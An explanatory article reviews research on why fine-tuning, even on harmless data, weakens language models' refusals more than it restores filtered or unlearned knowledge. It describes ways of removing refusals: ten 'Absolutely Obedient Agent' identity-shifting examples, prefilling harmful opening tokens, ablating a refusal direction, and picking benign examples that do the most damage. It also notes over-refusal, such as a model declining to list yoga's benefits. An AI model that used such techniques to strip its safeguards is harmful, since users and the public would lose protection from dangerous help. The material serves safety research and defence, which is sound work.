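# Why refusals and removed knowledge respond differently to fine-tuning

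## What are refusals, unlearning and data filtering?

Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering are three ways to keep a large language model from giving dangerous help. A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests that it could otherwise answer. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer shows knowledge of a chosen subject. Data filtering removes the text on a subject before training starts, so that the model does not learn it.

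Further training affects these safeguards differently. Companies and researchers routinely train models further for ordinary purposes, such as legal drafting or medical notes. This often weakens a model's refusals, even when the new data are harmless, but a model that was never trained on a body of dangerous knowledge does not learn it from harmless data. Unlearning is harder to classify, because an unlearned model may still contain the knowledge it no longer shows.

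### How developers train a model, and how others retrain it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. When the model makes poor predictions, the training algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. The model's knowledge is stored in these weights, and developers can't delete a fact from them as they would delete an entry from a database. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but doesn't reliably answer questions or decline to answer them.

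Developers give a model its habits in post-training, by showing it examples of good replies or by rewarding good replies and penalising bad ones. Fine-tuning is the general name for training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Anyone who has the weights can do it, and some companies that keep their weights secret will fine-tune a model on a dataset that a customer uploads. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall the copies or control what people do to them.

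Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe fine-tuning as a search for a change in the weights, Δθ, that makes the wanted answers as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ \big[\log p_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(a_1 \mid u_1, s_1) + \dots + \log p_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(a_m \mid u_m, s_m)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the original weights and m for the number of training examples. Each example has standing instructions s, a user's message u and the answer a that the trainer wants. The sum covers only the new examples and has no term for preserving old refusals or old facts, so either may shift while the model learns something unrelated.

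Full fine-tuning updates every weight. The usual less resource-intensive alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. For a square matrix 12,288 wide, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 2 adjusts 49,152. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues could cut the number of trainable parameters to as little as 0.01% of the total.

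In experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, reported in *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets typical of post-training. It fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could store. A small adapter may therefore have enough capacity to switch a habit on or off, but not to learn a large body of new facts. Anyone testing a safeguard has reason to try both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

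### Three safeguards and one obscure fact

Suppose that, as an experiment, a developer wants to stop a model from stating a harmless fact about turnip yellow mosaic virus, which infects plants in the cabbage family. The virus's shell is made of 180 copies of a single protein, and a model trained on enough virology will give that number when asked.

The quickest way to stop a model from answering a question is refusal training. The developer takes the finished model, pairs the question (and many like it) with a polite refusal, and trains on the pairs, or rewards the model whenever it declines. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes refusal training as the primary safeguard against malicious use. The model now replies that it cannot help, but the training only made that reply more likely for a certain kind of question. It wasn't designed to remove the number 180 from the model,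 and there is no particular reason to think that it did.

Unlearning aims to remove the effect of particular training data from a model. The developer names a forget set, which contains that data, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. The idea developed around privacy law. When a person demands that a company delete their personal data, the company wants a model like the one it would have had if it had trained without that data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for that aim. They complain that language-model research uses it far more loosely, for methods that make certain outputs less likely, scramble the model's internal processing of a topic, overwrite one fact with another, or train the model to reply "I don't know".

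Some of these methods are hard to tell apart from refusal training. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) lists a "refusal-based" family of unlearning methods, which, like refusal training, fine-tune the model on questions about the target paired with refusals. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) finds that most unlearning methods for generative AI suppress outputs and make no attempt to guarantee that the training data no longer affect the model. This is partly because true removal is difficult. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, it often means modifying all of a model's parameters, and even then it is hard to guarantee. So when the unlearned model answers the question about the virus with "60", or with gibberish, the answer alone does not show whether the 180 has been removed or only suppressed.

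Data filtering happens before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents related to biological threats from pretraining text and trained models from scratch on the rest. For the turnip virus, the developer would discard every document that gives the makeup of its shell, so the filtered model could only guess. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts filtering, which limits what a model acquires, with safety training, which teaches an already capable model to reject harmful requests.

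Filtering has drawbacks. The developer must decide what to leave out before an expensive training run, and changing that decision means another run. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that it is hard to ensure every harmful document is caught in datasets this large. It also reports emerging evidence that filtering prevents complex harms, such as help with weapons, better than simple ones, such as offensive text. Some methods are hybrids, such as *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with active suppression of the subject during pretraining.

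Developers also put filters around a finished model to block certain prompts or replies. These filters don't change the model's weights, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them.

### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

The replies of the four models (the original and its three safeguarded relatives) only partly show how the models differ. In the refusing model, the fact is suppressed, meaning that the weights still encode it but training has taught the model not to reveal it. The fact is missing from the filtered model because its weights never encoded it. Missing knowledge also includes facts that a model once held and truly lost. In the unlearned model, the fact could be either suppressed or missing, depending on what the unlearning method did to the weights.

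A model may still produce a fact that was deleted from its training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the example of a telephone number, which a model that has seen many other numbers may produce even after every copy is deleted. The same could happen with the turnip virus. Several other small plant viruses also have shells of 180 protein copies, and a model that has read about those might guess 180 for a virus it has never read about. To remove the fact reliably, the developer would also have to remove information about the related viruses, and perhaps the geometry that explains their shells, which would take away more and more of the model's legitimate knowledge of biology.

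In 2024 Li and colleagues expected unlearning to give deeper protection than refusals, because a user who tricked an unlearned model into cooperating would find no knowledge to extract. Whether it does depends on whether the unlearned knowledge is missing or only suppressed. They were doubtful about filtering, since users could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning. That concern applies to a determined attacker with the right data rather than a customer with harmless data.

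### Benign and adversarial fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues tested both adversarial fine-tuning, which is meant to undo a safeguard, and benign fine-tuning. For the adversarial tests, they trained their models on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from the removed domain. For the benign tests, they changed only the text, to WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used full fine-tuning for two of the adversarial runs and LoRA for the other two. If a safeguard fails after training on WikiText, the model is very unlikely to have learned the missing biology from that text.

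Whether fine-tuning is adversarial depends on its purpose as well as the content of the data. One dataset used by Qi and colleagues has just ten examples, none explicitly toxic, that train the model to put obedience to the user first. A moderator would find little to object to in the dataset, but training on it is adversarial because the aim is to break the model's refusals. Qi and colleagues also tried two benign datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, which are public sets of everyday instructions and answers.

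Whether fine-tuning data is harmless also depends on the safeguard. A virology textbook contains no harmful requests or examples of a model complying with them, but it would teach virology to a model that had the subject removed. A comparison between refusals and knowledge removal therefore needs benign fine-tuning data that excludes both harmful answers and the removed material.

### How researchers measure the outcome

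The standard measure for refusals is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. Qi and colleagues collected 330 such requests, 30 in each of 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. They had the language model GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and their "harmfulness rate" is the share that received a 5. Different requests or a more lenient judge would give a different figure for the same model, so it is more informative to compare a model's results on the same test before and after fine-tuning.

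Most researchers test for dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark that Li and colleagues built. *ICCU* (2026) counts 1,273 questions in it, each with four possible answers, so blind guessing scores 25%. The questions cover precursors and components of the dangerous facts, such as general methods for reconstructing viruses, because publishing a test of real weapons knowledge would spread that knowledge. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a workable sequence of steps.

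O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the test, without any knowledge of biology. They therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second version, with 1,076 questions, in which they show the model each answer separately and check which one it finds most probable. A rise on the ordinary test may mean that a model has got better at taking tests, but that explanation is less likely if its scores also rise on both stricter versions.

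Held-out loss is a finer instrument. Researchers take text that the model has not trained on and record the probability that the model gives to each token as it comes:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{1}, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

T is the number of tokens, and a lower L means better prediction. Suppose the next token is "180", the number of protein copies in the virus's shell. A model that gives "180" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on that token, and one that gives it 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. If fine-tuning raises that probability from 0.001 to 0.05, the loss falls to 3.0, although the model would probably still name another number when asked. Measuring loss can therefore reveal that a model is learning or relearning a fact before it can answer questions about it.

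A model whose general abilities were ruined would also score at chance on WMDP-Bio, so researchers test general ability too, most often with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. O'Brien and colleagues report separate scores for the 53 subjects outside biology and for school and college biology, which a well-targeted safeguard should not affect. The leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, so it barely distinguishes them, but it can still clearly reveal damage in the much smaller models that most of these experiments use.

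Refusals and knowledge are measured on different scales. An attack success rate can run from 0 to 100%. On WMDP-Bio, random guessing scores about 25%, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50%, so the range between ignorance and knowledge in their experiments is about 25 points. A ten-point gain is therefore 10% of the range for attack success but 40% of the range for WMDP-Bio.

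The attack success rate measures whether a model complies with a request, while the knowledge score measures how much it can answer correctly, so rescaling the numbers would not make them measure the same thing. An unlearned model may answer a forbidden question and get every detail wrong, and a judge without expertise could count that reply as a successful attack. A more careful comparison gives two safeguarded models the same fine-tuning and measures what fraction of the gap to its unprotected counterpart each has closed.

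### A week of arithmetic

Suppose somebody now fine-tunes all four models for a week on arithmetic problems with worked solutions. The data don't mention viruses and contain no harmful requests or refusals. At the end of the week, the same person asks each model how many copies of the protein make up the shell of turnip yellow mosaic virus.

After fine-tuning on arithmetic, the original model may still answer 180, or it may have become slightly worse at virology. The refusing model may still decline, but thousands of examples in which every question gets an answer may also have weakened its refusal enough for it to give the number, which it still has in its weights. If the unlearned model answers 180 and this isn't a lucky guess, the number must have been in its weights before fine-tuning, because the arithmetic cannot have taught it the fact. If it doesn't answer 180, the unlearning method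 may have erased the fact or only hidden it better. The filtered model has nothing to recover, though it might still arrive at 180 by analogy with other plant viruses.

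## How much refusal is lost to harmless fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning on harmless data usually makes a model answer more harmful requests. The increase ranges from almost nothing to about 70 percentage points, depending on the model, the data, the training settings and the text the developer wraps around each prompt.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models that already refused nearly all harmful requests: GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released. They used three kinds of training data. The first paired harmful requests with harmful answers. The second was the ten obedience examples described earlier, which they call identity-shifting data because the model learns to present itself as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". The third was harmless data from Alpaca, Dolly and a public set of instructions about images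 called LLaVA-Instruct.

The table shows what share of the responses to the 330 harmful requests received the worst possible harmfulness score before and after fine-tuning. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
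| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct, 1 epoch | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on harmless data did much less damage than fine-tuning on ten examples designed to cause it. Still, after training on Alpaca, Llama gave fully harmful answers to about 53 of 330 requests, or one in six, up from one before training, even though the training data didn't call for such answers. The starting rates differ between datasets because each has its own standing instructions, which Qi and colleagues kept the same before and after training.

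After harmless fine-tuning, both models were more likely to comply with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests.

### Newer models

In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of several newer open-weight models on 1,000 ordinary examples from a version of Alpaca. They measured safety as the share of replies that a judge model labels safe, so the score falls as attack success rises. On AdvBench, a collection of about 500 direct harmful requests, the score fell from 95.96% to 67.31% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and from 100% to 76.54% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B.

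Larger models weren't safer in these runs. The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 lost about 3 points on AdvBench, and the 27-billion-parameter version lost about 21. Guo and colleagues ran this plain fine-tuning as a control for a deliberate attack on refusals. They used the attack's training settings, which might be harsher than an ordinary customer would choose.

The measured loss of refusal depends heavily on the test. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 6 points on AdvBench, but its safety score on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 requests on 44 topics, fell from 78.86% to 34.77%. A developer who checked only AdvBench would have thought the model's refusals were nearly intact.

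Different models can also react differently to the same data. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three models of similar size on 10,000 random Alpaca examples, using LoRA for three epochs. They then tested the models on DirectHarm4, which contains 400 requests from four categories where fine-tuned models often fail. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compiled it in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. Attack success rose from 12.75% to 23.75% for Llama 3 8B, from 11% to 61.75% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 9.5% to 61.75% for Qwen2.5 7B.

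The attack success rate against Llama 3 nearly doubled on DirectHarm4 and rose from 3.5% to 21.5% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues are therefore generous in seeing no obvious safety drop. The difference between Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 is still large.

Llama 3 resisted attacks better than Qwen2.5 after fine-tuning on Alpaca, but worse after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned models on seven narrow tasks, including GSM8K, translation and medical questions. After GSM8K, attack success averaged 31% for Llama 3 and 16% for Qwen2.5 across three tests. On the same tests, the Alpaca runs averaged about 20% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2.5. The LoRA settings also differed between the studies, so the data may not be the only reason for the reversal.

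The narrow tasks weakened refusal by varying amounts. Llama 3's attack success rate was 14% after training on English-to-Chinese translation, less than half its rate after mathematics. Mistral 7B's was between 68% and 90% after every task, but the model already refused little before any fine-tuning, when its attack success rate on DirectHarm4 was 65.5%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also finds that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K substantially reduces refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful data does.

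The evidence on commercial fine-tuning services is more limited and older. The GPT-3.5 Turbo results from Qi and colleagues date from 2023, when OpenAI let customers control only the number of epochs. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned more recent commercial models from Google and OpenAI, but they reported results for those models only from the deliberate attack, so those results can't show what harmless customer data would do.

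### Some harmless examples do more damage than others

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the examples in Alpaca and Dolly that weaken refusals most. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave no fully harmful answers to their 520 test requests before fine-tuning. Training on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate to 13% on average, and training on the whole dataset raised it to 34.6%. With 100 examples chosen by their best method, the rate reached 71%, slightly more than the 65.8% they got from 100 openly harmful examples.

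That method compares the model's internal state at the end of each harmless example with its state at the end of known harmful examples, and picks the closest matches. Their other method estimates what a single training step would do. If z is a harmless example and z′ a harmful one, a step on z changes the loss on z′ by approximately

$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta)\rangle$$

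Here θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step, ℓ is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The two gradients (∇ℓ) measure how the loss on each example responds to small changes in the weights. When they point the same way, learning the harmless example also makes the harmful answer more probable.

When He and colleagues ranked examples by this quantity alone, the bottom 100 did about as much damage as the top 100. They then subtracted the same quantity computed for safe answers to the harmful requests. With this correction, fine-tuning on the top 100 Alpaca examples produced a 66.5% attack success rate, compared with 3.8% for the bottom 100.

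The most damaging examples were mostly lists, bullet points and mathematics. Randomly chosen mathematics problems also did more harm than random examples from general instruction datasets. An ordinary customer wouldn't pick the worst 100 examples by accident, so we can't infer typical losses from the 71% figure. But customers do have datasets made up entirely of lists or sums, and the week of arithmetic imagined earlier would be one of the riskier kinds of harmless fine-tuning.

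The DataShield method turns the same idea into a filter. Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and recorded the model's internal activations for both. The average difference between them gives a direction, v, associated with compliance. Each training example then gets the score

$$\text{CSS}(x) = \big(h(y') - h(y)\big)\cdot v$$

where y′ is the answer in the dataset, y is the answer the original model would give to the prompt x, and h is the average activation over an answer. A high score means that the dataset's answer lies further in the direction of compliance than the model's own. To save computing time, they approximate h(y) from the last token of the prompt.

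Removing the highest-scoring 20% of the 10,000 Alpaca examples reduced attack success on DirectHarm4 from 61.75% to 26.75% for Qwen2.5 and to 32.5% for Llama 3.1. Llama 3 ended at 14.25%, close to where it started. Attack success remained higher after filtering Dolly, with Llama 3.1 at 47%, compared with 80.5% without filtering. The Dolly results for the other two models are less reliable because the same row of figures appears under both, probably through a copying error.

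When Zhang and colleagues trained only on the 1,000 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples, Llama 3 ended at 1.5% on DirectHarm4 and Qwen2.5 at 0%, both safer than before fine-tuning. So harmless data can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them. Zhang and colleagues also found that open-ended questions with long answers tended to do the most damage, whereas He and colleagues found that lists and mathematics did.

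The amount of data has no consistent effect either. Fine-tuning on 1,000 random Alpaca examples did more harm to Llama 3 than fine-tuning on 10,000 (36.75% against 23.75% on DirectHarm4). For Qwen2.5, the larger sample did more harm (61.75% against 26.25%).

### Training settings

A higher learning rate moves the weights further at each step. The batch size is the number of examples used for each step, so smaller batches mean more steps per epoch. Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended settings for their main Llama-2 runs on harmless data, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128. When they raised the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and cut the batch size to between 16 and 64, harmfulness generally increased.

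The DataRx experiments covered a wider range of learning rates. When Zhang and colleagues raised the rate tenfold, from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, all three models lost substantially more of their safety on most tasks. Accuracy on the tasks usually improved too, so a customer who tunes the settings for accuracy alone could choose ones that do more damage to refusals.

Better training settings can avoid much of this loss. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) adjusted the learning rate, batch size and number of steps for Llama models trained on harmless datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly. Unsafe replies fell from 16% to about 5%, and the models stayed as useful as before. They argue that the loss of safety is often caused by poor settings rather than an unavoidable trade-off.

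Kwak and colleagues' percentages come from keyword matching, which checks replies for stock refusal phrases, so they aren't comparable with figures from a judge model. In experiments by He and colleagues, keyword matching counted 94.6% of replies as successful attacks, while a judge counted 71% of the same replies. Kwak and colleagues used keyword matching throughout, so their results can still be compared with each other, and the improvement is large.

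Gentler settings don't always prevent the loss. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) varied the LoRA scaling factor, which multiplies the adapter's contribution to the original weights. Gemma 3 1B complied with 30.2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on harmless English data. Afterwards it complied with 65.5% at a scaling factor of 8 and 44.1% at a factor of 2, an increase less than half as large.

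Results conflict on whether training for more epochs makes a model more harmful. Qi and colleagues found that more epochs on Alpaca didn't necessarily do so, perhaps because an overtrained model gets worse at answering anything, including harmful requests. Lyu and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose with more epochs. Hawkins and colleagues compared one epoch with three and found the largest changes after one.

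The amount of safety lost also depends on how training weights the tokens within each answer. Standard fine-tuning weights every token equally, even when most are boilerplate. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) reports that, on one set of legal questions, citations took up 81% of the total weight and the answers themselves only 5%. Shifting weight between these groups steadily changed how much safety the model lost, but not its accuracy on the task.

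### The text around the prompt

Developers usually place a user's message inside a template, which marks where the message begins and ends and may add standing instructions, such as a safety prompt telling the model to be helpful without causing harm. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K with five different templates, keeping the data, learning rate and number of epochs the same.

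With a plain chat template in both training and testing, attack success on DirectHarm4 rose from 2.75% to 11%. With a safety prompt in both, it rose from 0% to 18.08%, so training with the safety prompt left the model less safe than not using one at all. With the template that Qi and colleagues had used for Alpaca, it rose from 4.75% to 46.42%. The template, as well as the data, may therefore have contributed to their 2023 results.

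Lyu and colleagues got the best result by training with the plain template and adding the safety prompt only afterwards, which kept attack success at 1.08%. This made the model only slightly worse at mathematics. It solved 30% of the test problems, compared with 33.5% when the safety prompt was present throughout and 6.5% before fine-tuning. Much of the refusal evidently survived training, and whether the model refused depended on how closely the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

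AdvBench would have missed most of this. The model with 18.08% attack success on DirectHarm4 scored only 0.32% on AdvBench.

### What is general and what depends on the recipe

Hawkins and colleagues evaluated 357 models, nearly all of them fine-tuned versions of six small Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models. They used 1,000 harmless English examples and translations of them into eight other languages as training data. After fine-tuning in any of the nine languages, both Llama models complied with more harmful requests in English. Gemma 3 1B did too, except after training in Irish. Qwen3 0.6B usually complied with fewer, but this may reflect damage rather than safety, because it also complied with fewer harmless requests.

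Testing only in English could miss a serious loss of refusals. Gemma 3 4B's compliance with harmful requests in English barely changed after training on the English data, but after training on the Portuguese version, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Scores on a short version of MMLU didn't reliably track these changes, so a model can keep its general ability while its refusals weaken.

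Results can also vary widely between runs. The 13% average that He and colleagues found for 100 random Alpaca examples had a standard deviation of 8.6 points over five runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers usually run such experiments only once because of the cost. Small differences between studies therefore mean little.

Across several model families, fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data usually weakens refusals, though usually by less than data chosen to break them. The size of the loss depends on the training setup. After learning the same mathematics problems in a chat format, Llama-2-7b-Chat complied with anywhere from about 1% to 46% of the harmful requests in DirectHarm4, depending only on the templates. A developer can't infer the loss from the dataset's name or the model's reputation, and has to test the finished model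 with the template and languages its users will encounter.

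## Why do refusals give way so easily?

Refusal training leaves a model able to write the harmful answer, so fine-tuning only has to disturb whatever makes the model decline. Researchers disagree about what that is, where in the model it is located, and why training on summarization or arithmetic should disturb it.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divides the explanations into those about the model and those about the data. In the model, refusal may depend on the first few words of a reply, or on a small share of the weights. A model may also be "elastic" and tend to return to what it learned in pretraining, which uses far more data than refusal training. In the data, some harmless examples may resemble the refusal training data, or have other features that override it.

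### A wrapper around an intact ability

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) argued that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. If f is an ability from pretraining, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a small added transformation called a wrapper, and anything that removes g brings f back.

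They tested this on tasks simple enough for them to know what the model had learned. In one, they trained a small model to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, in some runs using only strings with exactly one more b than a. The model could get these right by counting the a's and adding one. It seemed to lose its ability to count a's, but deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of it. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state, could also still determine the number of a's. Larger learning rates sometimes changed the underlying computation.

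Jain and colleagues also trained small models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. With one method, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%. When they trained this model on twists again, the share reached 56% after 30 steps. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31% after 30 steps. The percentages are noisy, but all six fine-tuned models wrote twists more often than the control at both 30 and 300 steps.

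The control makes this good evidence that the ability to write twists survived. It is weaker evidence about harmless fine-tuning, because the retraining data contained what the models had learned to avoid. Jain and colleagues conclude that an unrelated task could remove a safety wrapper by accident, but their revival experiments don't test that. The wrapper idea explains why a harmful answer is still available, but not why harmless data would expose it.

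### A direction for refusal

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and the activations are the long lists of numbers that one layer hands to the next. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in these numbers. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts, and took the difference:

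$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They computed this at many layers and token positions and kept the version that controlled refusal best. Removing the component of the activations along r made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because it could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". The result held in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

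Later work suggests that refusal depends on more than a single direction. In a replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, so something else produced the remaining refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. *Minionese* (2026) describes research that separates a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing, so a model can apparently detect that a request is harmful and still answer it.

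A model also doesn't have to depend on one direction to refuse. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that left three models with four to six directions each, any of which could induce strong refusal by itself.

The effect of fine-tuning on these directions is less clear, because most measurements come from harmful data. According to *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples weakened Llama 3.1 8B's response along its refusal directions and moved the directions themselves. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that directions associated with harmfulness rotated by an average of 54.4° after harmful fine-tuning. These results are evidence against the simplest version of the wrapper idea, in which fine-tuning leaves everything beneath the wrapper unchanged.

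In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in six chat models, then removed the models' refusals by fine-tuning them on harmful examples. The probe still ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones. But probes did almost as well on base models that had never had refusal training, scoring 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models built from them (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Models evidently learn to distinguish harmful requests in pretraining, so the survival of this ability doesn't show that the machinery for refusing has survived too.

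### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, located refusal in the output. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of their harmful requests. To see how far into a reply the effect of safety training reaches, they took harmful answers and compared the chat model with its base model at each token k:

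$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\ \|\ \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here x is the request, y<k is the answer so far, and π is the probability that a model gives to each possible next token. The KL divergence, D, is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. The divergence between the chat model and the base model was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

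Two further tests show how much a reply depends on its opening words. The base model had no safety training, but when Qi and colleagues started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they started the chat model's replies with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

A model can learn this shortcut because a refusal, once begun, tends to continue as one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that if the opening already determines how a reply will continue, the gradients for later tokens are small, so safety training mostly changes the opening. This outcome isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as the standard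 method, and most of the advantage persisted well into the reply. The internal signs of harm also outlast the refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that these signs become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, when the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn is inserted and the activations are read there.

If refusal depends on the opening, protecting the opening should protect refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this by changing how much each token in the training data counts. Their method multiplies the usual gradient for token t by

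$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)]\big)$$

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model being trained, π_θ, makes the token more probable than the original model did. A larger β makes it shrink sooner. They set β high for the first five tokens and low for the rest.

They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three harmless tasks. The attack success rate was 1.5% before training. Ordinary training on dialogue summaries raised it to 23.4%, while training with the protected opening raised it to only 3.2%. The corresponding rates were 15.4% and 3.2% for database queries, and 3.3% and 2.0% for school mathematics. The protected opening reduced performance only slightly on summaries and queries, but it lowered mathematics accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. Results for Gemma 1.1 7B were less informative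 because ordinary training on these tasks barely affected its refusals.

Qi and colleagues changed how fine-tuning trained the opening tokens, and most of the damage disappeared. This is the most direct evidence for any of these explanations of why harmless data weakens refusals. It leaves open why training on harmless openings would change how the model begins its reply to a harmful request, a question that requires looking at the weights again.

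### Routing near the output

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that refusal training builds a route from the model's internal recognition of harm to a refusal at the output. They argue that harmless fine-tuning leaves the recognition intact but disrupts the last part of the route. Their evidence comes from Fisher sharpness, a measure of how strongly small changes in the weights affect a chosen answer.

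To compute it, they take N harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal. For one block of weights b (a single weight matrix in a single layer), the gradient gᵢ gives the effect of small weight changes on the log-probability of refusal i. The sharpness of the block is

$$A_b = \lambda_{\max}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}\Big) = \max_{\|v\|=1}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (g_i \cdot v)^2$$

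The matrix in the first bracket estimates the Fisher information, and λ_max is its largest eigenvalue. The second form is the average squared rate at which the refusals change when the weights move in the direction v that changes them fastest.

Safety training lowered the sharpness of refusals by roughly a factor of 100 across most layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one matrix of the final layer, while it fell further in many middle layers. The corresponding rise for correct answers to science questions was only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues infer that fine-tuning makes the final part of the pathway that produces refusals fragile.

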